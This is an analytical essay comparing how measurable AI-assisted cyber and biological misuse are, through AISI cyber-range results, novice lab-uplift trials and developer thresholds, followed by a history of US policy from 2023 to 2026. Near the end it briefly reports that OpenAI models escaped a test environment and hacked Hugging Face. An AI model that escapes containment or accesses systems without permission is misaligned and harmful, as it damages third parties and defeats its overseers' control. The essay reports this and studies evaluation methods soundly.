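Forecasters can disagree widely about biological risk. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made and discussed forecasts of global catastrophes, according to Rose Hadshar and the institute. The median superforecaster put the chance that engineered pathogens would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.01 percent, while the median biorisk expert put it at 1 percent. These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest because they predate ChatGPT and concern extinction, but the hundredfold gap raises the question of what such numbers mean.

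In his CSET paper, Lohn argues that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. One in three is a reasonable guess for the chance of rolling a star, since a third of the sides you have seen have one. But you have firm evidence for a star on only one side in six, and up to four in six could have one, because three sides are still unseen. Lohn calls the one in six Belief, which is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the four in six Plausibility, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it.

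He suggests asking experts to divide their judgement into three parts that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). The usual probability is then *C* / (*C* + *N*), which leaves ignorance out. An expert who says 25 percent might mean 0.25 for, 0.75 against and no ignorance. Another might mean 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance. Both give the same probability, but the second expert thinks almost nothing is known.

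Lohn doesn't compare cyber with biology, though he notes that cyber intrusions are common enough for analysts to collect statistics on them. His method shows why the comparison is difficult. The numbers in this table are invented to match the probabilities in the earlier example.

| Event | Evidence for (Belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
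| Major cyberattack | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 20% | 24% |
| AI-assisted epidemic | 0.003 | 0.197 | 0.80 | 1.5% | 80% |

Cyber ranks first by Belief and by probability, and biology ranks first by Plausibility. An official who wants to act on firm evidence would therefore start with cyber, while one who wants to guard against anything the evidence can't rule out would start with biology. The epidemic would also kill far more people, which these rankings don't take into account and which is another reason to start with biology.

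Ignorance also affects how analysts combine forecasts. Suppose two experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of a catastrophe. If both treat the remainder as ignorance, their combined Belief is 32 percent, because neither has offered evidence against a catastrophe. If both treat the remainder as evidence that it won't happen, a standard method gives about 4 percent. Survey organizers who ask only for a probability can't tell which their experts meant.

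Lohn's remedy would add little work. Officials would still ask for a probability, but they would also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He admits that the answers would still be attempts to measure the unknowable, and that different ways of combining them can give strange results. The less researchers know about a danger, the higher its Plausibility, so an official who set a budget by Plausibility alone would favour whichever threat researchers had studied least.

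Others would go further and avoid numbers. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, rejects forecasts of human extinction as a basis for policy. Such forecasts have much less evidence behind them than estimates of cybercrime. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) judge how AI will change the risk of terrorism, but not by how much. They think AI-assisted planning will probably lead to more attempts and more successes, but that physical obstacles will limit how severe attacks become. This approach avoids false precision, but it can't settle whether cyber or biological misuse should rank first if AI is making both worse.

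## How well each danger can be measured

Tests of AI models can replace some of the guesswork in forecasts of how much AI helps attackers. Cyber tests closely resemble real attacks, because a model can attack a simulated network, called a cyber range, from start to finish, and its commands work there much as they would on a company's computers.

A written biology test can show whether a model can troubleshoot a failed experiment, but it doesn't measure whether a person could get the materials, has the manual skill or could deal with everything else that goes wrong in a laboratory. SecureBio thinks the need for physical work also makes it harder to say which result should cause alarm. Cybersecurity experts had warned for years that models were passing milestones toward becoming useful hacking tools, whereas dangerous help with biology will probably increase gradually, with no clear threshold.

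### Attacking a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing frontier models, has tracked how well AI models can hack since 2023. Many of its tests are single puzzles in which a model must find a weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A real attack takes dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

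According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 Anthropic's model became the first to finish the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions were equally able, chance alone would produce a lead this large for the newer one nearly one time in five. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a range modelled on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

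AISI also measures the length of task a model can complete without help. It takes a set of shorter hacking problems, times human experts on some and estimates the time for the others. It then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 had revised this to every 4.7 months. The length grows slightly less than threefold in a year at the slower rate and nearly sixfold at the faster one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

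The test is almost too easy for these models. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI can calculate how long a task the best models can complete only because it limits how much text a model may process on each task. Without that limit, they succeed too often for the calculation to work. The trend is therefore least reliable for the newest models, which officials most want to know about.

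### The range that was meant to last

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy. Its simulated company has much stronger security than the one in The Last Ones, and the designers did not plant a route into it. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two models had solved it.

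| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row are much firmer evidence than 6 out of 10, because a model that succeeded only three times in four on average would have about a 3 percent chance of achieving them. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools, which it hadn't seen on its earlier ranges.

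Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists what the test left out. Automated protection ran on the machines, but nobody was watching the network or responding to an intrusion. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. Its software lacked the latest patches, and the testers had turned off a standard Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems from the start. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will test the next version from both outside and inside the network.

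The testers had also disabled the models' safeguards, so a member of the public couldn't simply have repeated the attack. But users of open-weight models can remove the safeguards themselves, and Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, expects those models to have comparable abilities during 2027.

Haigh warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. The lack of defenders makes Zero Energy too easy, but its strong security may make it harder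 to break into than a typical target.

Other researchers are working on these gaps. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) sets out an experiment that runs attacks on the same network with and without AI agents defending it, to measure how much difference the defence makes. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes an open range that outsiders can use to check results. Models completed a fair share of its realistic attacks and found flaws that weren't part of the test.

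The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test models on real systems. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38 percent, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also solved the Zero Energy test in every completed run, so how dangerous it looks depends heavily on the test.

AISI measured what the models could do alone, so none of these results measures uplift, which is how much a model helps a human attacker. For someone who can't hack, the two are nearly the same, because that person would get nowhere without the model. A gang that already breaks into company networks would mainly save time and money, and a test on a cyber range without a comparison group can't show how much. Biology has the opposite problem, because its best study had a comparison group but was far from a real attack.

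### Biology on paper

The early experiments in biology tested only planning. In a 2024 study at RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams plan a biological attack as if they were terrorists. Some teams could use the internet, and others could also use a language model. Experts judged whether the plans would work and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because the models are several generations old and the teams never had to carry out their plans.

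Sceptics had good reason to be dissatisfied with the evidence from those years. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the research in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) and judged much of it speculative or weak in method. They thought the available studies did not point to an immediate risk from the models of the time. They also argued that a useful test must start from a specific account of how AI would lead to harm, because otherwise nobody knows what a high score means.

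Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, conclude by contrast that models can already guide a motivated person to a biological weapon. They think safety testers put too much trust in tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. As a counterexample, they describe a Norwegian extremist who did complicated chemistry to build a bomb. They think a language model can put the main elements of such a project into words. They also questioned three models from 2024 about producing a live virus and judged the guidance accurate.

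Brent and McKelvey's evidence is too thin for that conclusion. The conversations show that a model can give good answers to people who know what to ask and can tell a good answer from a bad one. A novice may not be able to do either. Brent and McKelvey also did not compare users of AI with users of the internet alone, so they can't say how much the models added. The example of one successful bomber tells us little about how many others tried and failed. But they are right about safety testing that a company may declare a model safe because it assumes, without checking, that a novice will lack the practical skill.

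SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index combines a model's results on several of the written tests into one score, which makes them easier to track over time. The tests cover skills such as troubleshooting failed experiments and writing code for laboratory machines. Scores have clearly risen from one generation of models to the next. But a refusal lowers the score, so added safeguards have left some newer models scoring below older ones in the same family.

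Suppose an older model answers every question on a test and gets 60 percent right. Its successor refuses 30 percent of the questions and gets 80 percent of the rest right, so it scores only 56 percent although it is more capable. Anyone who removed its safeguards would have a better assistant than the score indicates.

A reader commenting on SecureBio's essay asked how anyone could prove that a higher score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory, rather than just better at passing tests. Written tests have become more realistic, but adding more of them can't answer that question. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks that use raw experimental data, because the tidy charts in scientific papers may hide how ambiguous laboratory results usually are. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026)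 examines whether models can recreate specialised software whose developers have withheld some of the details.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) comes closer to measuring misuse because the researchers tested people as well as models. They recruited 57 novices, 47 of whom had a background in science or engineering. But the participants only answered questions or wrote code.

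### 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with physical laboratory work (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with hardly any laboratory experience. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety filters.

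Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and took a safety course, but they had no instructions for the tasks. The staff who judged the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

The main outcome was success at the three core tasks, which four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) achieved. Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6, so the result is consistent with almost any effect of AI except an enormous one.

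Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19 percent of participants would finish without AI and 40 percent with it. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. If 6.6 percent succeed without AI, a trial would need roughly 600 people, about four times as many as took part, to be likely to detect a doubling of that rate.

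Other measures gave signs of modest help. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps into which the researchers divided the tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. By this estimate, there is about an 86 percent chance that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than a planned analysis would.

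A 1.4-fold improvement falls far short of the scenario the Forecasting Research Institute gave its experts, in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus. It would still matter if many people were trying. The trial isn't a fully independent check on the forecasts, because Luca Righetti, a senior author, also produced one of the main estimates of the risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

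### Why the trial settles little

The trial was easier than a real attempt in that participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. It was harder in that they could work only during the sessions, without help from anyone else, and had just four hours of training in using a language model. Two in five of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. The AI group became less confident over the weeks that the models were helping.

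In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the mid-2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong materials. Models from 2026 did better. The novices may therefore have failed partly because of errors that developers have since fixed. But better advice doesn't prove that a new group of novices would succeed, and nobody has repeated the trial with the newer models.

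This finding seems to conflict with Brent and McKelvey's claim that models from 2024 were already accurate, but both could be right. Brent and McKelvey knew what they were looking for and could steer a conversation towards it, while the students had to trust whatever the model told them. A model might therefore be a real help to people with partial training even though it does little for beginners, the only group included in the trial.

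Some biologists doubt that inexperience is much of an obstacle. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio to argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which the organisers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. But very few people in either group completed all the core tasks, so basic skills alone were not enough for most of them.

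Automation could also change what a novice needs to do by hand. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built a laboratory in which AI agents plan molecular biology experiments and run the instruments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, thinks such laboratories can reduce the skill their users need, but notes that people built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with equipment failures, and that the scientists did not test whether a novice could do anything dangerous with it. A trial in which everyone works at a bench would still not measure this kind of help.

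Laboratory trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished the laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time newer models were in use. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November and published on 1 December. AISI can test the next model on the same range in a few days. Repeating the biology trial would take eight weeks and another 153 people, and would really need four times as many people.

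### What companies did without clear answers

AI developers could not wait for better biology tests before releasing their models. The largest companies have set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have promised to apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI both applied these safeguards for biology before cyber, without firm proof that a model had reached the biology threshold.

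In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against misuse for biological and similar weapons. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them, but it could no longer clearly rule this out. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, also as a precaution, without definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI did not treat a model as High in cyber until February 2026.

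By August 2026, OpenAI was saying it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached Critical, the top level in cyber, and in September it classified Astra as Critical. A model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy later came close to reproducing the second condition, though on a simulated network and with a narrower goal. No biological test comes that close to the event a company's threshold describes.

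A company that has to be sure its model is safe will add safeguards earlier when the test for a danger is weak. Suppose a new model has a one in five chance of being dangerous in cyber and the same chance in biology. A good cyber test catches 95 percent of dangerous models, a weaker biology test catches 60 percent, and neither raises false alarms. If the model passes both tests, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1 percent in cyber but only to about 9 percent in biology. A company that won't accept more than a 5 percent chance in either field could release the model without extra cyber safeguards but would have to add biological ones.

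Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend that thresholds include a margin of safety to allow for uncertainty in the estimates. Engineers similarly design a bridge to hold more than the heaviest load they expect.

Companies probably had other reasons besides weak tests to act on biology first. The worst biological outcome is far deadlier than the worst cyber one, so a company might accept less risk there even if its tests were equally good. A model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help, which is a much lower bar than attacking a well-protected target alone. Blocking requests may also lose a company less business in biology, because few customers need help with dangerous viruses, while many programmers need a model to look for flaws in their own software. The order in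 which the companies acted is therefore poor evidence of which danger they considered greater.

### Should measurability count in a ranking?

Analysts have good reason to leave measurability out when judging how serious each threat is, because it depends on researchers' instruments rather than on the danger itself. If an analyst gave cyber extra points for being measurable, AISI could move it up the ranking by building another cyber range, even though no attacker had become more capable. A better biology trial would likewise move biology up, even if it found that AI gave no help.

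The difference in how well the two dangers can be measured is a reason to manage them differently, though it doesn't settle which should come first. For cyber, officials can set a rule that depends on a test result, such as requiring a company to warn software makers before it releases any model that completes a certain simulated attack on a network. A similar rule for biology would depend on a score that nobody can yet translate into a level of danger. Officials might do better there with precautions that don't depend on exact measurement, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

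Good measurement can also distort which dangers get attention. A result such as 3 out of 10 is easier for journalists to report and officials to track than "we don't know how much this helps". More broadly, Raman and colleagues describe a model's capability as an imperfect proxy for risk, and warn that concentrating on specialised thresholds for advanced abilities can draw effort away from harms that AI already causes. On that view, the comparison between cyber and biology may be prominent partly because companies have written thresholds for both.

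Poor measurement can also distort attention. When nobody can test a frightening claim properly, its supporters can treat every null result as inconclusive and every high quiz score as a warning. Hong and colleagues' trial was inconclusive about small effects, but it was evidence against very large ones, at least for novices using 2025 models. Anyone who had been certain that those models would let ordinary students make viruses should have become less certain. Further trials would be wasted on anyone whom no result could make less worried.

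The advantage of cyber tests also shrinks as the harm gets larger. A cyber range shows whether a model can take over one company's network, which is good evidence about theft and ransomware. A catastrophic blackout would also depend on how quickly engineers could restore power, and no range covers the operators, spare parts and emergency plans that affect this. Cyber is by far the better measured danger for an analyst concerned with ordinary intrusions, but both cyber and biological tests cover only the early part of an attack that could cause mass deaths.

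## Testimony and policy agendas from 2023 to 2026

Members of Congress began hearing about cyber and biological misuse of AI in early 2023, before researchers had built most of the tests that now measure these dangers. US policy gave biology special treatment in 2023, addressed biology and cyber together in 2025, and turned to cyber alone in an executive order of June 2026. Analysts warned about both dangers throughout. The evidence suggests that the government turned to cyber when it did more because of Anthropic's Mythos model than because of anything analysts told Congress.

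### What Congress heard in 2023

In February 2023, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, told the House intelligence committee that synthetic biology and AI deserved more attention. *Jason Matheny Statement to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* treated them as separate threats and, at this point, associated AI mainly with cyber. He said synthetic biology could let a state, a group or one person build viruses that killed many millions, on purpose or by accident, and that AI could produce new cyber weapons and disinformation on an unprecedented scale.

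A month later, Matheny (2023) addressed cyber and biological misuse together in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*. He told a Senate committee that AI might help people design biological weapons. Of the eight actions he recommended, the first was for the Department of Homeland Security to keep its cyber strategies up to date with AI, and the last was to invest more in biosecurity, but he didn't say that the order reflected their importance. He gave the same reasons for worrying about every kind of misuse: companies were developing the technology faster than agencies could adapt, and intelligence officers would struggle to tell malicious use from harmless use.

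Biology got much more attention at a Senate hearing in September, recorded in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023). Senator Maggie Hassan, who chaired it, opened with the risk that AI could help terrorists develop unconventional weapons. She also asked about a researcher who had told senators that his team got instructions for a biological weapon out of Meta's AI system for $800 and a few hours' work. Gregory Allen of CSIS devoted his opening statement to armed drones, pathogens and forged media, and didn't discuss cyberattacks.

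Jeff Alstott of RAND mentioned biological, cyber and nuclear weapons but singled out biology. He said that existing AI could help non-state actors carry out attacks that would cause pandemics. RAND was still running its experiment on attack planning, which later found no significant benefit from a language model. Alstott may have had other evidence, but the trial gave little support for such a confident claim.

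Alstott also said that no agency had clear responsibility for stopping someone from releasing a model that would predictably get millions of people killed. He said existing agencies could handle most uses of AI, such as self-driving cars and medical devices.

The third witness, Dewey Murdick, directed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *Written testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick*, Murdick (2023) said legislators should choose among the many threats people brought to them by asking how soon and how much a technology will matter, whether the government already has the plans and powers to deal with it, and whether those plans can change as circumstances do.

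Murdick said AI could already help with things such as deceptive messages, disinformation and planning a terrorist attack. He thought recent coverage of chatbots and pandemics "may exaggerate the threat", because much of the same information was already online.

Murdick played down the risk from chatbots, but not the threat of biological attack. He noted that the law did not require DNA suppliers to screen orders, and he wanted Congress to make screening compulsory, as did Alstott. The two witnesses disagreed about how much AI had changed the danger but agreed on one of the main remedies, which a legislator could have adopted without resolving that disagreement.

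Murdick also warned that any ranking would go out of date. A low-priority threat could "jump toward the top of the list next month or in two years". He wanted the government to keep tracking the threats it had put aside.

### A lower threshold for biological models

Six weeks after the September hearing, President Biden signed the executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023). It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. Its definition of a dangerous model included models that could automate powerful cyberattacks or help a non-expert make a biological weapon.

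The reporting rule was stricter for biology. It applied to most models if training took more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA and protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Specialised biological models are much smaller than general-purpose ones, so the higher threshold would not have covered them. The start-up EvolutionaryScale used about 10^24 operations to train ESM3, a protein model it released in 2024. That was ten times the biological threshold but a hundredth of the general one.

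The rule singled out biology for attention that no specialised cyber model received, but the gap between the thresholds doesn't mean that officials thought biological models were a thousand times more dangerous. Computing power is a rough measure of what a model can do, and a harmless model of crop proteins could pass the lower threshold as easily as a dangerous one.

Biden also ordered work on screening synthetic DNA, and told research-funding agencies to require their grantees to buy from suppliers that screened. For cybersecurity, he asked agencies to assess the risks to critical infrastructure, had the Treasury report on how banks should manage AI-related security risks, and started trials of AI that finds and fixes flaws in government software. The biological measures therefore focused more on keeping materials from attackers, and the cyber measures more on strengthening defences.

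Alstott had asked for several of these measures in September, including reports on large computing clusters and checks on DNA orders. The timing alone is weak evidence of influence, since officials had been drafting the order for months and many other people wanted the same things. Stronger evidence comes from Politico, which reported in December 2023, citing a recording of an internal RAND meeting, that RAND had played a key role in drafting the order and had promoted its reporting requirements. The documented link between analysts and policy is therefore RAND's part in the drafting, not the public testimony.

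In an October 2024 national security memorandum, President Biden directed the government's AI Safety Institute to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. He assigned classified cyber testing to the National Security Agency (NSA). On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which ended the reporting rule, including its lower threshold for biology.

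### Side by side in 2025

Cyber and biological misuse remained concerns in federal policy after the change of president. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI continued testing for both cyber and biological misuse.

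The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July. It recommended that the government test frontier models for cyber and biological risks. Its biosecurity section proposed requiring institutions that receive federal research funding to use DNA suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and helping suppliers share information about suspicious customers. Other sections proposed stronger cyber defences for critical infrastructure. The plan did not rank the two risks.

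None of this shows that the 2023 testimony had an effect. Officials may have remembered it, but CAISI inherited its subjects from the Biden administration, and biosecurity specialists were asking for DNA screening long before today's chatbots existed.

In December 2025, a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on AI and biology. Jassi Pannu, a doctor at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argued in *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD* (Pannu, 2025) that Congress was overlooking specialised biological models. Like the Belfer Center, Pannu distinguished language models, which could make attacks more likely, from specialised models, which could make them worse. Companies had started testing language models for biological risks, but developers of specialised models often released them without basic safety assessments.

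Pannu wanted Congress to give CAISI the authority to decide which few biological models posed a risk to society, and enough staff to revise that judgement at least every six months. Her proposal addressed much the same problem as the revoked threshold, but used a list of dangerous abilities instead of a measure of computing power. It would not affect most biological research, though someone would have to keep the list current. She also asked for a law on synthetic DNA.

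She did not compare biology with cyber, and the subcommittee had not asked her to. Hearings are a poor guide to how analysts rank the two because a committee chooses the subject and invites people who work on it, and they naturally explain why it matters.

### From Mythos to the June order

Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the company said that the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities.

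Within weeks, the White House was planning an executive order. In mid-May, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, presumed that officials were acting on cyber risk and added that they might also be growing more aware of biological risk. The order Trump eventually signed dealt only with cyber risk.

*AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) gives the best account of how the policy came about. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed the administration to take the cyber abilities of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seriously. Politico, which Frazier cites, reported that Bessent worried about infrastructure and the financial system, and thought that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was moving too slowly. The link between a model and a policy is documented in this case, although the evidence comes from what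 unnamed officials told reporters.

Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that Trump called off the signing of the order in late May after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, lobbied against it overnight. The White House had already invited AI executives to the ceremony. Trump said he didn't want to obstruct the US lead over China. He signed a nearly identical version of the order on 2 June.

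The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to design a secret test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the NSA uses the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process as a compulsory licence.

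Most of the other provisions are about defence. Trump gave agencies 30 days to start protecting government networks, help small operators such as rural hospitals and local utilities get security tools, and set up a clearinghouse where government and companies coordinate how they search for software flaws and distribute patches.

The order doesn't mention biology. The NSA could designate a model as covered if it excelled at hacking, but it would have no basis for designating one that was mediocre at hacking, however much that model helped someone make a biological weapon. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements with companies, but biological risk no longer counted in the process that had the president's attention.

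Lawyers saw the order as partly a continuation of earlier AI policy and partly a change. Mondaq's *New AI Executive Order Calls For Frontier Model Security* (2026) compares it with the voluntary testing commitments that the Biden White House obtained from AI companies in 2023, "now reoriented around cybersecurity and national security concerns". The 2023 commitments had named both biosecurity and cybersecurity as major sources of risk. The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) calls the order the Trump administration's first direct response to the national security implications of advanced models.

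### The hearing of 4 June

Two days later, a House subcommittee on cybersecurity heard testimony about the same models. Its chairman, Andy Ogles, praised the order and spoke mainly about cyberattacks, according to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). He then said the danger "does not stop at cyber attacks", because the same models could help someone through the hardest steps of making a biological weapon. He was especially worried that a foreign company might copy an American model and release it without safeguards.

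The hearing came too late to influence the order, but the witnesses gave reasons to doubt that Mythos was a turning point. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He said the latest models' hacking abilities matched forecasts made more than a year earlier and were not a sudden jump. The forum has an interest in presenting its members' work as predictable, but AISI's measurements also showed hacking abilities rising quickly well before April 2026.

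Joyce (2026) reported in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* that Google's threat intelligence group, which she leads, had found criminals using an AI model to help discover a previously unknown software flaw and build a tool to exploit it. They planned to use the tool on a large scale, but Google and the software's maker patched the flaw first. It was the only confirmed case Google had seen of attackers developing such an exploit with AI, though Joyce expected that others were already in use.

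Joyce added that attackers don't need the most capable model, since they can get good results from a weaker one by building software around it. That is a problem for the June order, which provides for early access only to the most capable models. The NSA's testing of new models doesn't stop criminals from using older ones they have downloaded.

Jack Cable, who runs a company that secures AI-written code, gave a figure that supports the order's emphasis on defence. He said software makers had fixed 6 percent, or about 90, of 1,500 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had disclosed through its work with Mythos. Cable sells a way to prevent such flaws, but he took the numbers from Anthropic. If they are right, the shortage was in fixing flaws rather than finding them.

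### Eighteen days without Mythos

On 12 June, ten days after the voluntary system began, the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to the Khaleej Times' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026).

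In late June, the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the remaining export controls after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic said it had added safeguards. It was also working with other technology companies on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its rules.

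Cyber was probably the main reason for the restriction, since Mythos 5 was best known for finding software flaws. But the public explanation was national security in general, including fears that military intelligence services in China or Russia might misuse such models. A model that is good at hacking may also be good at biology, and export controls keep both abilities from foreign users. The directive is therefore weaker evidence that officials ranked cyber above biology than the June order is.

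OpenAI also delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The government did not order the delay, but after 12 June a company had good reason to think that an order might follow.

### A coordinator with little power

Congress had already created a White House office to coordinate cyber policy, which gave cyber one political advantage over biology in 2026. Frazier doubts the office was coordinating that policy. Bessent seems to have driven the response to Mythos, and neither he nor Cairncross knew in advance that Trump would postpone the order. The office has 85 staff and few legal powers of its own, so the director's influence depends on his standing with the president. Frazier wants Congress to give the director primary responsibility for national cyber strategy, as it once did for the president's trade representative.

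Under the June order, Cairncross advises the NSA on which models to cover and helps design the voluntary framework. He defended its approach at a security conference in August, shortly after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. In CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026), he says formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours and prefers a network of contacts between government and industry that could adapt after a breach.

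That approach may work for software, but it would be a poor model for biology, where defences take much longer to prepare. Cairncross was talking only about cyber. But if the June framework later expands to cover biology, as some analysts want, officials can't simply copy its method.

### Both dangers again in the autumn

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the companies promised to monitor their models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also promised to stop models from hacking or accessing systems without permission, a natural concern after the Hugging Face attack.

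Biology returned to a White House document four months after the June order left it out. The companies have to maintain internal controls, check that they work, hire outside auditors and have an independent board committee review the findings. But Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement. A company could fulfil its promise with either thorough or superficial biological testing.

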